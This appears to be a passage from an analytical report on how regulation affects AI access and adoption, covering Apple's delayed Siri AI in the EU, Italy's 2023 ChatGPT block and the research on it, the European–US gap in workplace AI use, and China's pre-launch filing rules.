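If Apple eventually launches Siri AI once a working system for rivals is ready, that would suggest safety concerns caused the delay, whereas a launch soon after a political concession would suggest bargaining. mobiFlip suggests that an agreement in a separate dispute, over alternatives to Apple's App Store, had cleared the way for Siri AI, though this is one journalist's guess. If so, it would look like bargaining, because an app store settlement doesn't make an assistant safer.

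### The position in December 2026

Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, held a video call on June 30. The EU called it "constructive", but Stanciuc (2026), in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*, found no sign that they had agreed on much. iOS 27 came out in September without Siri AI for EU iPhones. In June, Apple had accused regulators of refusing to work constructively with it to find a way forward. On October 13, it added a sentence to its small print about working constructively with the EU to find one.

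By early December Apple had announced no release date. Gurman expects nothing before 2027, and mobiFlip guesses spring 2027, partly because the first delay ended in spring. There was no prominent report of a formal Commission decision on Siri AI or of any change to the interoperability duty, so any pressure from Apple had not yet changed the law. According to Markeviciute, the Commission's three-year review of the DMA, published shortly before the dispute, concluded that the law was working and needed more enforcement.

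That review gives some idea of what Europeans might gain by waiting. Firefox's daily users on iPhones doubled in Germany and France under a related duty to let people choose their browser. Markeviciute objects that the review contains no proper estimate of costs and benefits, and opening up a browser is much less sensitive than opening up an index of someone's messages.

European iPhone owners can still use ChatGPT or Gemini as ordinary apps, so they mainly lack an assistant built into the phone. European developers may be worse off, because they can't test Siri AI features on iOS 27, even for apps they sell in America. In *Supported end-to-end testing route for EU-based developers targeting Siri AI*, one of these developers, Noel133708, asked Apple for a lawful way to test them, and an Apple engineer replied with a link to the form for interoperability requests.

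## Italy's four-week block of ChatGPT in 2023

OpenAI's ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy almost overnight at the end of March 2023, four months after its public release. Italians were already using it, whereas Europeans never had Siri AI on their iPhones. ChatGPT returned to Italy four weeks later, and people in neighbouring countries had access throughout. Economists used the interruption to estimate what access to AI is worth.

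### The order and OpenAI's concessions

On March 20, 2023, a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation and on March 31 announced an immediate temporary limit on OpenAI's use of Italians' data. In a press release printed by VareseNews (2023), the Garante said that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and, more importantly, lacked a legal basis for collecting it. The Garante particularly objected to mass collection for training. ChatGPT also had no age check.

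These were complaints under the GDPR, but the Garante acted unusually fast. Its president issued the order alone under an emergency procedure, and the order would lapse unless the four-member board confirmed it within a month, according to Il Foglio (2023).

The order restricted data processing, and a chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type. OpenAI itself therefore blocked users in Italy, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reported, and offered to cooperate. It had 20 days to report what it had done to comply, and risked a GDPR fine. Matteo Salvini, a deputy prime minister, complained that Italy would fall behind the rest of Europe.

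On April 11 the Garante set conditions for lifting the limit and gave OpenAI until April 30 to meet them (Garante Privacy, *ChatGPT*, 2023). ChatGPT came back on April 28. OpenAI had made its privacy policy easier to find, introduced an age check to keep out children under 13, and added a form for refusing the use of personal data in training, none of which required a new model. According to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*, the form was for people throughout the EU, so one national regulator had changed the product for the other member states too.

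### Why researchers wanted to study a sudden loss

Comparing ChatGPT users with non-users reveals little about the tool's value, because skilled or enthusiastic people tend to adopt new tools first and might have produced more anyway. In Italy, everyone lost access on the same day, without warning, for reasons unrelated to how much programmers or companies gained from ChatGPT. Neighbouring countries had the same privacy law and still had access, which made them a natural comparison group for a difference-in-differences analysis.

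Losing a tool is different from getting it late. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day wastes time looking for a replacement when it disappears. Someone who has never used it avoids that problem but also hasn't learned anything from using it.

Three of the four main studies use public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and collaborate on code. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) presented first results while the block was still in force. Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced it with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) tracks programmers for much longer. The fourth study, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), examines share prices.

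| Study | Sample | Comparison group | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) | About 8,000 programmers | Austria, France | Working days just before and after the block began | Software releases down about 50% for two working days, then no clear difference |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) | Over 36,000 programmers | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days before and four after | No overall change in output, but an increase among less experienced users |
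| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 programmers | France, Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | Productivity down 6.4%, or 8.7% in the first-week sample |
| Bertomeu and colleagues | Listed Italian companies | Similar European companies | The four weeks of the block | Value of the more exposed companies down about 9% relative to less exposed ones |

### Did programmers produce less?

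The 50% fall was small in absolute terms, at roughly two dozen missing releases over two days. A release is a packaged version of a program that other people can install. The fall appeared only among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation. On an average day only 2.4% of this group published a release, and the sample included about 960 such programmers in Italy. Total activity on GitHub did not fall significantly. Delaying a release from Monday to Thursday also does little harm.

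Kreitmeir and Raschky tested four measures of activity in each of two groups over those two days, and only this one of the eight results was significant. If the tests were independent, at least one of the eight would look significant by chance about a third of the time.

In their larger study, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that programmers who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later were about 8% more likely to produce something on a given day of the block. Project owners also accepted more of these programmers' proposed changes. More experienced programmers resolved fewer reported problems, though the evidence for that is weaker. The newer programmers may have done better without ChatGPT because it was often wrong about code in 2023 and beginners were the least able to notice. The paper cites a test in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect, and readers overlooked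 the errors 39% of the time. ChatGPT may also have distracted people.

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about beginners. They measured productivity by counting the projects people started, the changes they saved and the changes they proposed to other people's projects. This total fell by 15.2% during the block among the quarter of users who had joined most recently, but did not change significantly among more experienced users. The number of new programming languages people took up also fell, by 8.4%, but that result is only weakly significant.

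Bonabi and colleagues argue that the earlier study's four days were too short a period to capture the effects on software projects. That can't be the main reason the two studies disagree, because Bonabi and colleagues' estimate for the first week, which includes those four days, is larger than their estimate for the whole month.

The studies may disagree partly because they count activity differently. The main measures in the 2024 paper record only whether someone was active on a given day, while *Beyond Code* counts every action. A programmer who normally saves ten changes on a Monday, but saves eight without ChatGPT, looks unchanged by the first method and a fifth less productive by the second. Yet Kreitmeir and Raschky report a similar pattern when they count actions. The studies also use different comparison countries and define beginners differently (the newer half of users in one, the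 newest quarter in the other). None of these differences clearly explains why one study finds a gain for beginners and the other a 15% loss.

The longer study's monthly average also combines uneven weekly results. Compared with the week before the block, activity was about 8% lower in the first week and 7% lower in the fourth, with no significant difference in the two weeks between. The fourth week included April 25, a public holiday in Italy and Portugal but not in France. Bonabi and colleagues adjust for the number of working days, but not for people who also took the Monday off to make a long weekend. The first week is therefore better evidence of disruption than the fourth. It is still unclear whether beginners gained or lost.

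### What the share prices measured

Bertomeu and colleagues classed companies by how much of their industry's work ChatGPT could do or speed up. Software and professional services, for example, were highly exposed. They compared Italian companies with other European companies of similar size and profitability in the same industry. The fall was larger for small and young companies, which suggests that investors expected ChatGPT to help newcomers catch up with established rivals.

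A 9% fall is far too large to reflect four weeks of lost work. If a company's shares are worth 15 years of its profits, one month's profit is 1/180 of its value, or about 0.6%. Even a company that earned nothing in April should therefore have lost less than 1%.

Investors may instead have feared that Italy would keep restricting AI. The shares did not recover notably in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which is consistent with that fear but also with some other problem that hit these companies in April. To test whether exposed companies were generally weak, Bertomeu and colleagues looked at a 2022 warning about Italy's credit rating and found no similar fall. That makes general weakness a less likely explanation, but doesn't rule out every other event of April 2023.

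The Italian stock market as a whole did not change significantly. The 9% is a difference between two groups of companies, so it doesn't measure a loss to the Italian economy.

### How users got around the block

OpenAI blocked internet addresses in Italy, so Italians could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a person's traffic through another country. On Monday, April 3, the first working day of the block, Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on a scale of 0 to 100, according to Kreitmeir and Raschky. Use of hard-to-detect entry points to Tor, a network that hides users' locations, rose by about a tenth over that week. The search figure doesn't measure how many people regained access to ChatGPT.

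Every successful workaround made the block less effective and its measured effect on output smaller. Suppose (the figures are invented) that losing ChatGPT reduces a programmer's output by 10%, but 40% of programmers keep using it through a VPN. Average output then falls by only 6%, although it falls by 10% among those who lost access. Including programmers who had never used ChatGPT also makes the average fall smaller. If only a third had been using it, an average fall of 6.4% would mean a fall of about 19% among users.

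Bonabi and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by analyzing the first week separately, because they thought few people would have had time to set up a VPN. But searches for VPNs peaked on the first working day, so that sample probably includes many people who had already bypassed the block. Employees of large companies had fewer ways around it, since many employers prohibit VPNs on their networks. This is one reason a study of independent programmers may understate the disruption elsewhere.

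Switching to a rival chatbot was harder. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard remained accessible, but Bonabi and colleagues found that Bard reached the EU only in July 2023 and Claude only in May 2024. GitHub Copilot, a paid code-completion tool, was still available. *Beyond Code* found similar effects in programming languages that Copilot supported and in those it didn't, so switching to Copilot probably made little difference.

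### Why a month in 2023 says little about a year's delay now

Over four weeks, people can postpone work or return to old habits, especially if they expect the tool to come back, and companies have no reason to retrain staff or reorganise. Over a year, foreign competitors have time to redesign whole jobs around AI, and those without it may fall behind in ways that a count of saved code changes from the first month would not capture.

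The tools have also changed. In 2023 programmers copied answers from ChatGPT, many of them wrong. By late 2026 AI agents could write, run and correct large pieces of software by themselves. If beginners did benefit from the block because ChatGPT had been misleading them, that finding can't be applied to much more reliable systems.

A year-long delay would not necessarily cause twelve times the loss of a month-long one, however. People waiting for one product in 2026 can usually use a competitor's, and they don't lose a tool they already depend on. The Italian studies don't establish how large the loss from a longer delay would be. A four-week block also can't explain why relatively few Italians use AI at work today.

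### The fine and the move to Ireland

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned. On November 2, 2024, it fined OpenAI 15 million euros and ordered a six-month public information campaign. It accused OpenAI of failing to identify a legal basis before training its models, explain its use of data, check users' ages or report the leak of March 2023 to the Garante. It also said OpenAI had failed to run an earlier information campaign that was a condition of ChatGPT's return.

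OpenAI challenged the decision in Rome's court of first instance. The court suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled the whole decision on March 18, 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The court ruled that the Garante was the wrong authority to make the decision, and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

When ChatGPT launched, OpenAI had no office in the EU, so each country's authority could act against it. The company created an Irish subsidiary on March 24, 2023, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment on February 15, 2024. From then on, Ireland led on cross-border cases. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before that date. The court disagreed, ruling that a pending case must go to the new lead authority unless the first authority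 has made its final decision. Under that ruling, the Garante should have sent the whole file to Ireland more than eight months before it imposed the fine.

OpenAI thus changed regulators mid-case by opening an office, without moving its business or changing the law that applied to it. The effect resembles regulatory arbitrage, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) presents it. The dates don't show that OpenAI intended this. It set up the subsidiary six days before the Italian order, and a company with millions of European users has ordinary reasons to open a European office. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, treats the authority's procedural defeat as equivalent in practice to losing on the merits.

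### Other regulators and DeepSeek

Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations in 2023, and the EU's data protection authorities set up a joint taskforce, but ChatGPT remained available in those countries. By March 2026 none of them had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The Rome court noted that some had passed their files to Ireland.

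The same article argues that the temporary block achieved more than the fine, because OpenAI changed its product within weeks. That is probably right about Italy, where the block worked because OpenAI wanted to come back and could easily meet the conditions.

The company behind DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, did not make similar concessions. At the start of 2025, after the chatbot had gained millions of downloads within days, the Garante restricted two Chinese companies' use of Italians' data through the service (Garante Privacy, 2026). Cross-Border Data Forum attributes the restriction to a failure to engage with the GDPR's requirements. It was still in force in March 2026, so Italians had waited more than a year for official access, compared with four weeks for ChatGPT.

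National authorities can still take such action after the Rome judgment. A company without an EU establishment can face a separate regulator in each country, and the GDPR lets national authorities take urgent temporary measures even when another country's regulator leads the case. In July 2026, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, the Garante imposed a 158,000-euro fine on the American company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with virtual characters. The Garante faulted the company for, among other things, protecting minors poorly and appointing an EU representative late.

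## Why fewer Europeans than Americans use AI at work

By early 2026 ChatGPT had been back in Italy for almost three years, but only about a quarter of Italian workers used generative AI in their jobs, compared with 43% of Americans. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* blames scarce capital and skills more than the AI Act, though it partly accepts the common explanation that the Act has frightened company boards and kept their lawyers busy. Research published in 2026 also points to skills, and to how companies are managed. It is less clear whether regulation is one of the reasons European managers behave differently.

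### How large the gap is

The best comparison comes from *Mind the Gap*, for which Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers in seven countries the same question, whether they used generative AI for their job. They received about 5,000 responses per country in May and June 2025 and about 3,000 in January and February 2026. Desmarais's *Why is Europe falling behind the US on AI adoption at work?* gives the figures for the countries in the middle.

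| Country | Workers using generative AI, early 2026 | Privacy and AI law |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 43.0% | No national privacy law or general AI law |
| United Kingdom | 36.3% | Close copy of the GDPR, no AI Act |
| Sweden | 35.6% | GDPR and AI Act |
| Netherlands | 35.6% | GDPR and AI Act |
| Germany | 31% | GDPR and AI Act |
| France | 28% | GDPR and AI Act |
| Italy | 25.6% | GDPR and AI Act |

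Adoption averages 32% in the six European countries, 11 percentage points below the United States. American users also spend more time with the tools. American workers as a whole spent 5.2% of their working hours using AI, roughly double the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than triple the share in Germany, France and Italy. The gap is also growing. Between the two surveys, adoption rose by 3.6 points in the United States but by no more than 1.1 points in Germany, France or Italy.

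Comparing firms is harder. Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, found that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. Until that November, the US Census Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, and 7% of American firms said yes, compared with 4% in the EU. Bick and colleagues used the relationship between this narrower measure and overall AI use in Europe to project that 34% of American firms used AI for any purpose. But when the Census Bureau began asking about any purpose, it found that 17% of firms used AI, or 19% of those with at least ten employees, about the same as in the EU.

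Bick and colleagues think the Census Bureau's question misses many firms that use AI because it is so general, whereas Eurostat's names specific technologies. An earlier American questionnaire that listed technologies gives this some support. It found 8.8% of firms using AI when the standard question found 5.0%, although it also covered a longer period. But the 34% figure is a projection, and the surveys of workers are much firmer evidence that Europe is behind.

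Late launches can't explain much of the gap, because few leading models reached Europe late and most Europeans could already get ChatGPT. When Bick and colleagues wrote, it had a free version in all seven countries, and its standard subscription cost $20 in the United States and about 20 euros plus tax in Europe.

### Different jobs and different employers

Office workers use AI more than waiters do, so a country with more office workers will have higher adoption than another even if people in the same job use AI equally in both. Bick and colleagues measured how much of the gap comes from such differences, using a standard method called an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition.

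Suppose (the figures are invented) that 60% of Americans work in offices and 40% elsewhere. In the United States 60% of office workers and 20% of the others use AI, so overall adoption is 44%. In Europe only 40% work in offices, where 50% use AI, and 20% of the others do, which gives 32%. The gap is 12 points. The next step is to calculate what European adoption would be if each group used AI as much as its American counterpart:

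40% × 60% + 60% × 20% = 36%

Europe's mix of jobs therefore accounts for 8 (44 minus 36) of the 12 percentage points. The other 4 arise because European office workers use AI less than American ones do.

Among employees in both surveys combined, the average gap in AI use between Americans and Europeans was 10.9 percentage points. Differences in occupation, industry, firm size, education, age and sex together accounted for 6.1 points, or 55% of the gap. About two thirds of the 6.1 points came from occupation, industry and firm size, and the rest from education, age and sex. Firm size matters because workers in large workplaces use AI more. In the United States, 53% of workers in establishments with more than 250 employees used it, compared with 26% in those with fewer than ten.

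Individual countries differ widely from the average. In Sweden these characteristics account for the entire gap, so Swedes use AI about as much as Americans in similar jobs. In Britain they account for none of it, and British adoption would be even lower if Britain had the American mix of workers and firms.

When Bick and colleagues added whether an employer encourages its staff to use AI, their calculation accounted for more than 95% of the gap in five of the six European countries and 67% in Britain. Encouragement alone accounts for 80% of the average gap. That figure can't be added to the earlier 55% because the two overlap, since the industries and large firms that use AI most also tend to encourage it.

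Among workers whose employers gave them neither AI tools nor training, 47% of those encouraged to use AI did so, compared with 10% of those who weren't. The share of employees with both encouragement and a tool from their employer was 42% in the United States, 17% in France and 16% in Italy. Training made no clear difference once encouragement and tools were taken into account.

Brookings' *Mind the gap* (2026), a summary of the paper, says that management practices drove most of the gap, but the paper itself calls its evidence correlational. An employer may start encouraging AI because the staff already use it. Encouragement is also close to being part of adoption, since a company that has decided to use AI will buy licences and tell people to use them. The finding that European employers encourage AI less therefore partly restates that fewer of them have adopted it, and the reason for their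 reluctance still needs explaining.

### How regulation could be part of the reason

Lawyers at an insurer in Lyon, for example, might not know whether the GDPR allows staff to paste customers' claims into a chatbot. To be safe, the company might buy no licences and never mention AI. Its employees would then report in the survey that they had received no encouragement to use AI, and the calculation would attribute their low use to the employer, although the employer was reacting to the GDPR.

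The AI Act could have a similar effect. From February 2025 it required companies to make sure that staff who use AI understand it. The European Commission's guidance applied this even to a firm whose employees write advertisements with ChatGPT, according to *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council at BCCI, which advises Bulgaria's chamber of commerce. The duty is light and is not on the Act's main list of breaches that lead to fines, but a manager who has heard only that a new law carries large fines may not know that.

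Regulation could also have affected the mix of jobs. American investors backed fewer European deals after the GDPR, especially in data-heavy industries. If this left Europe with fewer technology companies, it also left Europe with fewer of the jobs in which people use AI most. The calculation would count that as a difference in industry rather than an effect of the law.

Some historical evidence suggests that management matters in its own right. American companies also invested more than European ones in computers and software from the 1990s, long before the GDPR. Bick and colleagues cite research that found American firms were better managed, including at their sites in Europe, which had to follow European law. The research attributed most of these firms' higher returns from information technology to better management. However, this evidence concerns an older technology, and putting a customer's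 file into a spreadsheet did not raise concerns about sharing it with another company.

### Sweden and Italy have the same EU law

The ten-point difference between Swedish and Italian workers is almost as large as the difference between the United States and Europe. The spread among firms is wider. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that 42% of Danish firms, 37.8% of Finnish firms and 35% of Swedish firms used AI in 2025, compared with 5.2% in Romania, 8.4% in Poland and 8.5% in Bulgaria. All six countries have the GDPR and the AI Act, so the text of those laws can't explain the differences between them. Richer countries generally have higher adoption, as they did with earlier technologies.

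National authorities may enforce the same law differently, but that doesn't seem to explain why AI adoption is lower in some European countries. Italy's Garante took action against both ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and Italian adoption is low, but French workers use AI only slightly more than Italians do, even though France never blocked ChatGPT. Bulgarian firms also don't seem unusually afraid of the law. Among those that had considered AI but didn't use it, 50% said the legal consequences were unclear, compared with 54% across the EU. They cited a lack of expertise slightly more often than firms elsewhere.

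Adoption can also rise quickly while the law stays much the same. Germany's statistics office, Destatis, reports in *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class* that 37% of German firms used AI in 2026, up from 26% a year earlier in the Eurostat data. A firm counts as a user even if only one department has tried AI, so this share can rise faster than the share of workers using it, which had barely moved in Germany by early 2026.

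The comparison within the EU can't detect an effect that is the same everywhere. If EU law reduced adoption by five points in every member state, Swedes would still be ten points ahead of Italians. The law might also reduce adoption more in countries with many small firms, because a small firm without a lawyer may give up where a large one would spend a few thousand euros on advice.

Britain is outside the EU and doesn't have the AI Act, yet its rate of AI use at work is within a percentage point of Sweden's and the Netherlands'. This suggests that the Act had done little to reduce use at work by early 2026, when many of its duties did not yet apply. The comparison can't show whether the GDPR reduces use, because Britain has almost the same law.

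### Employment law and rules on competition

Some rules differ between EU member states, and Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used those differences to look for an effect. They combined Eurostat's surveys of firms for 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025, covering 24 industries in 15 EU countries.

Cette and colleagues examined whether strict national rules go with low adoption particularly in the industries most exposed to those rules. Rules on dismissing staff, for example, should matter most where people change jobs often. If strict countries lag further behind in the more exposed industries than in others, the rules are a more likely cause than some general national weakness. This follows the logic of difference-in-differences, with less exposed industries as the comparison group. Simply comparing strict and lenient countries would mix the effect of the rules with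 every other difference between, say, Denmark and Greece.

They found that adoption was negatively associated with three kinds of regulation. Each coefficient below is the change in adoption, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the measure of regulation.

| Type of national regulation | AI use overall | Use of at least three AI technologies |
|---|---|---|
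| Digital market regulation, in industries that rely on digital skills | −0.74 (weak evidence) | −0.79 (weak evidence) |
| Employment protection, in industries with high staff turnover | −0.49 (strong evidence) | −0.54 (strong evidence) |
| Rules that limit competition among key suppliers | −0.10 (moderate evidence) | −0.08 (weak evidence) |

The result for digital markets is the largest and the least reliable. Taken literally, −0.79 means that one standard deviation more regulation lowers the share of firms using at least three AI technologies by almost 9 percentage points. That can't be right as a prediction, because the average share over the period was under 8%. Much of the variation in the regulation measure comes from differences between industries, which the analysis removes, so one standard deviation is far larger than any realistic difference between countries' rules. The countries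 also had similar scores on the index, so a few unusual ones can sway the estimate. Cette and colleagues call the result only indicative.

The index dates from 2018, before the DMA and the AI Act, and covers competition policy, such as merger control and rules on access to data. It doesn't measure how strictly a country applies the GDPR. The coefficient therefore doesn't measure the effect of Europe's AI rules.

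The evidence on employment protection is better. If dismissing or reassigning people is slow and expensive, a company gains less from software that changes what those people do. Employment protection laws may well reduce the use of AI, but they don't regulate privacy or AI safety, so relaxing the AI Act would not change their effect.

Firms that adopt AI buy electricity, telecommunications and professional services. Where national rules protect the suppliers of these services from competition, the suppliers can charge more, which raises the cost of adopting AI. Cette and colleagues estimate that the effect is small, and it is no longer statistically significant when they look at 2025 alone.

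Skills and management are more clearly associated with adoption. Cette and colleagues' coefficients for the use of at least three technologies were 0.20 for computer training and expertise and 0.18 for "organisational capital", which mostly reflects investment in managerial skills. The link with management fits Bick and colleagues' survey, in which workers used AI more if their employers rewarded good performance. The link with training is harder to reconcile with the same survey, in which AI training made no clear difference. However, Cette and colleagues measured general computer training together with whether firms employ computer specialists.

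The study can't estimate the effect of the GDPR or the AI Act. All 15 countries are in the EU, so none of them shows what adoption would be without those laws.

### What firms give as their reasons

Eurostat also asks firms that don't use AI what stopped them. Its figures look very different depending on which firms they describe. Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) puts missing skills first, at 70.3%. But as the AI Council at BCCI explains, this is a share of the firms that had considered AI and decided against it, and those make up only 11.1% of EU firms. Of that group in 2025:

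- 70.3% lacked the relevant expertise
- 53.6% were unsure about the legal consequences
- 52.7% worried about breaching data protection and privacy
- 17.8% thought AI would not be useful to them

Legal doubts were common among these firms, and about 6% of all EU firms had them. If all of those had adopted AI, the share of EU firms using it would have risen from 20% to 26%. That overstates the effect of legal doubts, because firms could give several reasons for not using AI. Fewer than 30% of the whole group, or about 3.3% of all EU firms, did not mention a lack of expertise. If a lack of expertise is enough to stop a firm, removing every legal worry alone would have raised adoption to about 23% at most.

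*Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) uses Eurostat's figures for all medium-sized and large firms. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 9.3% reported concerns about privacy and 8.1% reported unclear legal consequences, slightly more than among medium-sized firms. Yet 55% of these large firms used AI, compared with 17% of firms with 10 to 49 employees. Legal worries evidently don't prevent adoption when a company has the people to deal with them. Firms in Denmark and Finland, where adoption is highest, mention a lack of expertise more often than average, perhaps because a firm discovers what it lacks only when it seriously considers a project.

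About 69% of EU firms neither used AI in 2025 nor had considered it. Eurostat didn't record their reasons, and many of them may think AI is useless to them. The fact that only about 2% of European companies said AI wasn't useful is therefore weak evidence for Markeviciute's conclusion that they understand its usefulness.

Cette and colleagues found that the obstacles associated with low AI adoption changed over time. Averaged over 2021 to 2024, industries where more firms cited legal, ethical or privacy worries were less likely to use several AI technologies (a coefficient of −0.16), while practical obstacles (missing skills, poor data and incompatible systems) had no clear association with use. In 2025, the practical obstacles were associated with lower use (−0.27), and the association for legal, ethical and privacy worries was no longer statistically significant.

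Firms still worried about the law. The share of reluctant firms citing data protection rose from 48.8% in 2024 to 52.7% in 2025, but legal worries no longer distinguished industries with low adoption from the rest. One possible reason is that firms with the necessary skills learned to work within the rules. The finding is somewhat fragile, because firms tend to report several obstacles at once, which makes the effects of each hard to separate.

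The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) names high costs and skill shortages as the barriers to wider use of AI. In a survey that the Commission published in October 2026, 42% of small and mid-sized firms said they used AI or automated management systems. The survey defines the technology more broadly than Eurostat does, so the 42% doesn't mean that adoption has doubled since 2025.

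### How much of the gap regulation could explain

After Bick and colleagues account for differences in jobs, firms and workers, 4.8 points of the 10.9-point gap remain. Regulation would explain about 45% of the gap if it caused all of that remainder by making employers reluctant to adopt AI, but almost none if employers were reluctant for other reasons.

The 45% is probably far too high an estimate of the effect of the GDPR and the AI Act. Sweden has both laws, yet no gap remains there after the first step. If EU law had reduced AI use in Sweden by almost five points, something else, such as unusually good management, would have had to offset it. A gap does remain in Britain, but the AI Act can't be responsible for it. National employment law may explain part of the remaining gap in some countries, but Cette and colleagues have no American data to measure how much.

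The 45% ceiling assumes that regulation did not shape Europe's mix of industries and firms. If decades of European rules are the reason fewer Europeans work for large technology companies, regulation could explain more than that. But this would be an effect of European economic policy as a whole, because the AI Act is too recent to have shaped that mix.

Nobody has yet asked a representative sample of European employers whether they avoid encouraging AI because of the law. Comparing American and European offices of the same multinational, with the same managers and AI licences, would come closer to isolating the law's effect. The surveys of workers also took place before the Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. They count only the AI that people know they are using, so they can miss AI built into a search engine or a phone, and some of the products missing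 from Europe were of this kind.

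## China's approval before launch

EU countries share the same laws on AI and data protection, so it is hard to tell how much those laws reduce the use of AI. China and the United States differ more sharply, because a company in China can't offer the public a chatbot until the authorities have cleared it, a step that American law does not require for an ordinary chatbot. By the official count, more than 700 million people in China were using generative AI by June 2026, far more than would be expected if strict rules generally slowed adoption.

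### From the draft to the Interim Measures

The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT came out. The draft required generated content to be true and accurate, which no chatbot could guarantee. A company whose model produced forbidden content would have had three months to retrain it to prevent a repeat. The final text, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect on August 15, 2023. It calls for companies to take "effective measures" to make content more accurate. It has no three-month deadline, and it relies on penalties in existing laws instead of the draft's fines of up to 100,000 yuan.

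The regulator also narrowed the rules' scope. Under the draft, every company offering generative AI to the public would have needed a security assessment. The final Measures require one only for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, though that description fits almost any general chatbot. They exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A car maker can therefore write its internal reports with a model that the regulator has not cleared.

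The draft Measures would have required companies to check their users' real identities. The final Measures dropped this requirement, but separate rules on synthetic media already require such checks, for example by phone number or identity card, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*.

### What a company has to do

Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou has built its own model and wants to launch a chatbot. It has to take these steps:

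1. Test its training data and the model's answers, and write up the results as a security assessment.
2. Make two filings, one for the algorithm with the central CAC and one for the generative AI service with the provincial office. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call this "dual filing".
3. Wait until the national CAC lists the service as filed. "Filing" sounds like a notification, but in practice it works as an approval.
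4. Display the model's name and filing number prominently in the app or on its product page.
5. Label what the chatbot generates. Rules in force since September 2025 require labels that people can see and hidden ones in a file's metadata.

An app that only calls a model someone else has already filed can register with the local office instead, which is easier. Both kinds of app must display the filed model they use. Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) carries a notice reminding companies in Beijing to add the labels too.

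The tests in the first step are mostly about content. A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024 lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, breaches of commercial law and violations of people's rights. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks and put at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and it may refuse no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The second set must include questions about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss China.

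### How many services have passed, and how quickly

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had completed filings for 64 services by December 2023 and 302 by December 2024 (Cui, 2025). It added 446 during 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By October 31, 2026, the total had reached 1,245, and local offices had registered another 955 apps that use filed models, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Filings have risen from about 37 a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in 2026.

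In February 2026, Beijing officials, who had begun giving applicants one-to-one guidance, said filing in the city took two months on average, according to *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The FDA's median review of a new drug took 9.6 months, though two months is a larger part of a chatbot's useful life than of a drug's. The filing figure covers only Beijing, and officials were presenting it as an achievement. It probably excludes the months a company spends preparing its tests, as well as any company that gave up.

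User numbers have grown along with the filings. *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users* (Cao, 2026) reports 602 million users in December 2025, up 141.7% in a year, which implies about 249 million at the end of 2024. The number had passed 700 million by June 2026, according to China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026).

| Date | Services filed | Users of generative AI | Share of population |
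|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | about 249 million | about 17% |
| December 2025 | 748 | 602 million | over 42% |
| June 2026 | – | over 700 million | over 50% |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | – | – |

The user figures come from the China Internet Network Information Center, a state body. *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (Wang, 2026) describes the latest one as an estimate. The CAC reported more than 600 million registered users for December 2024, over twice the centre's implied figure for the same month, presumably because many people had signed up for several services.

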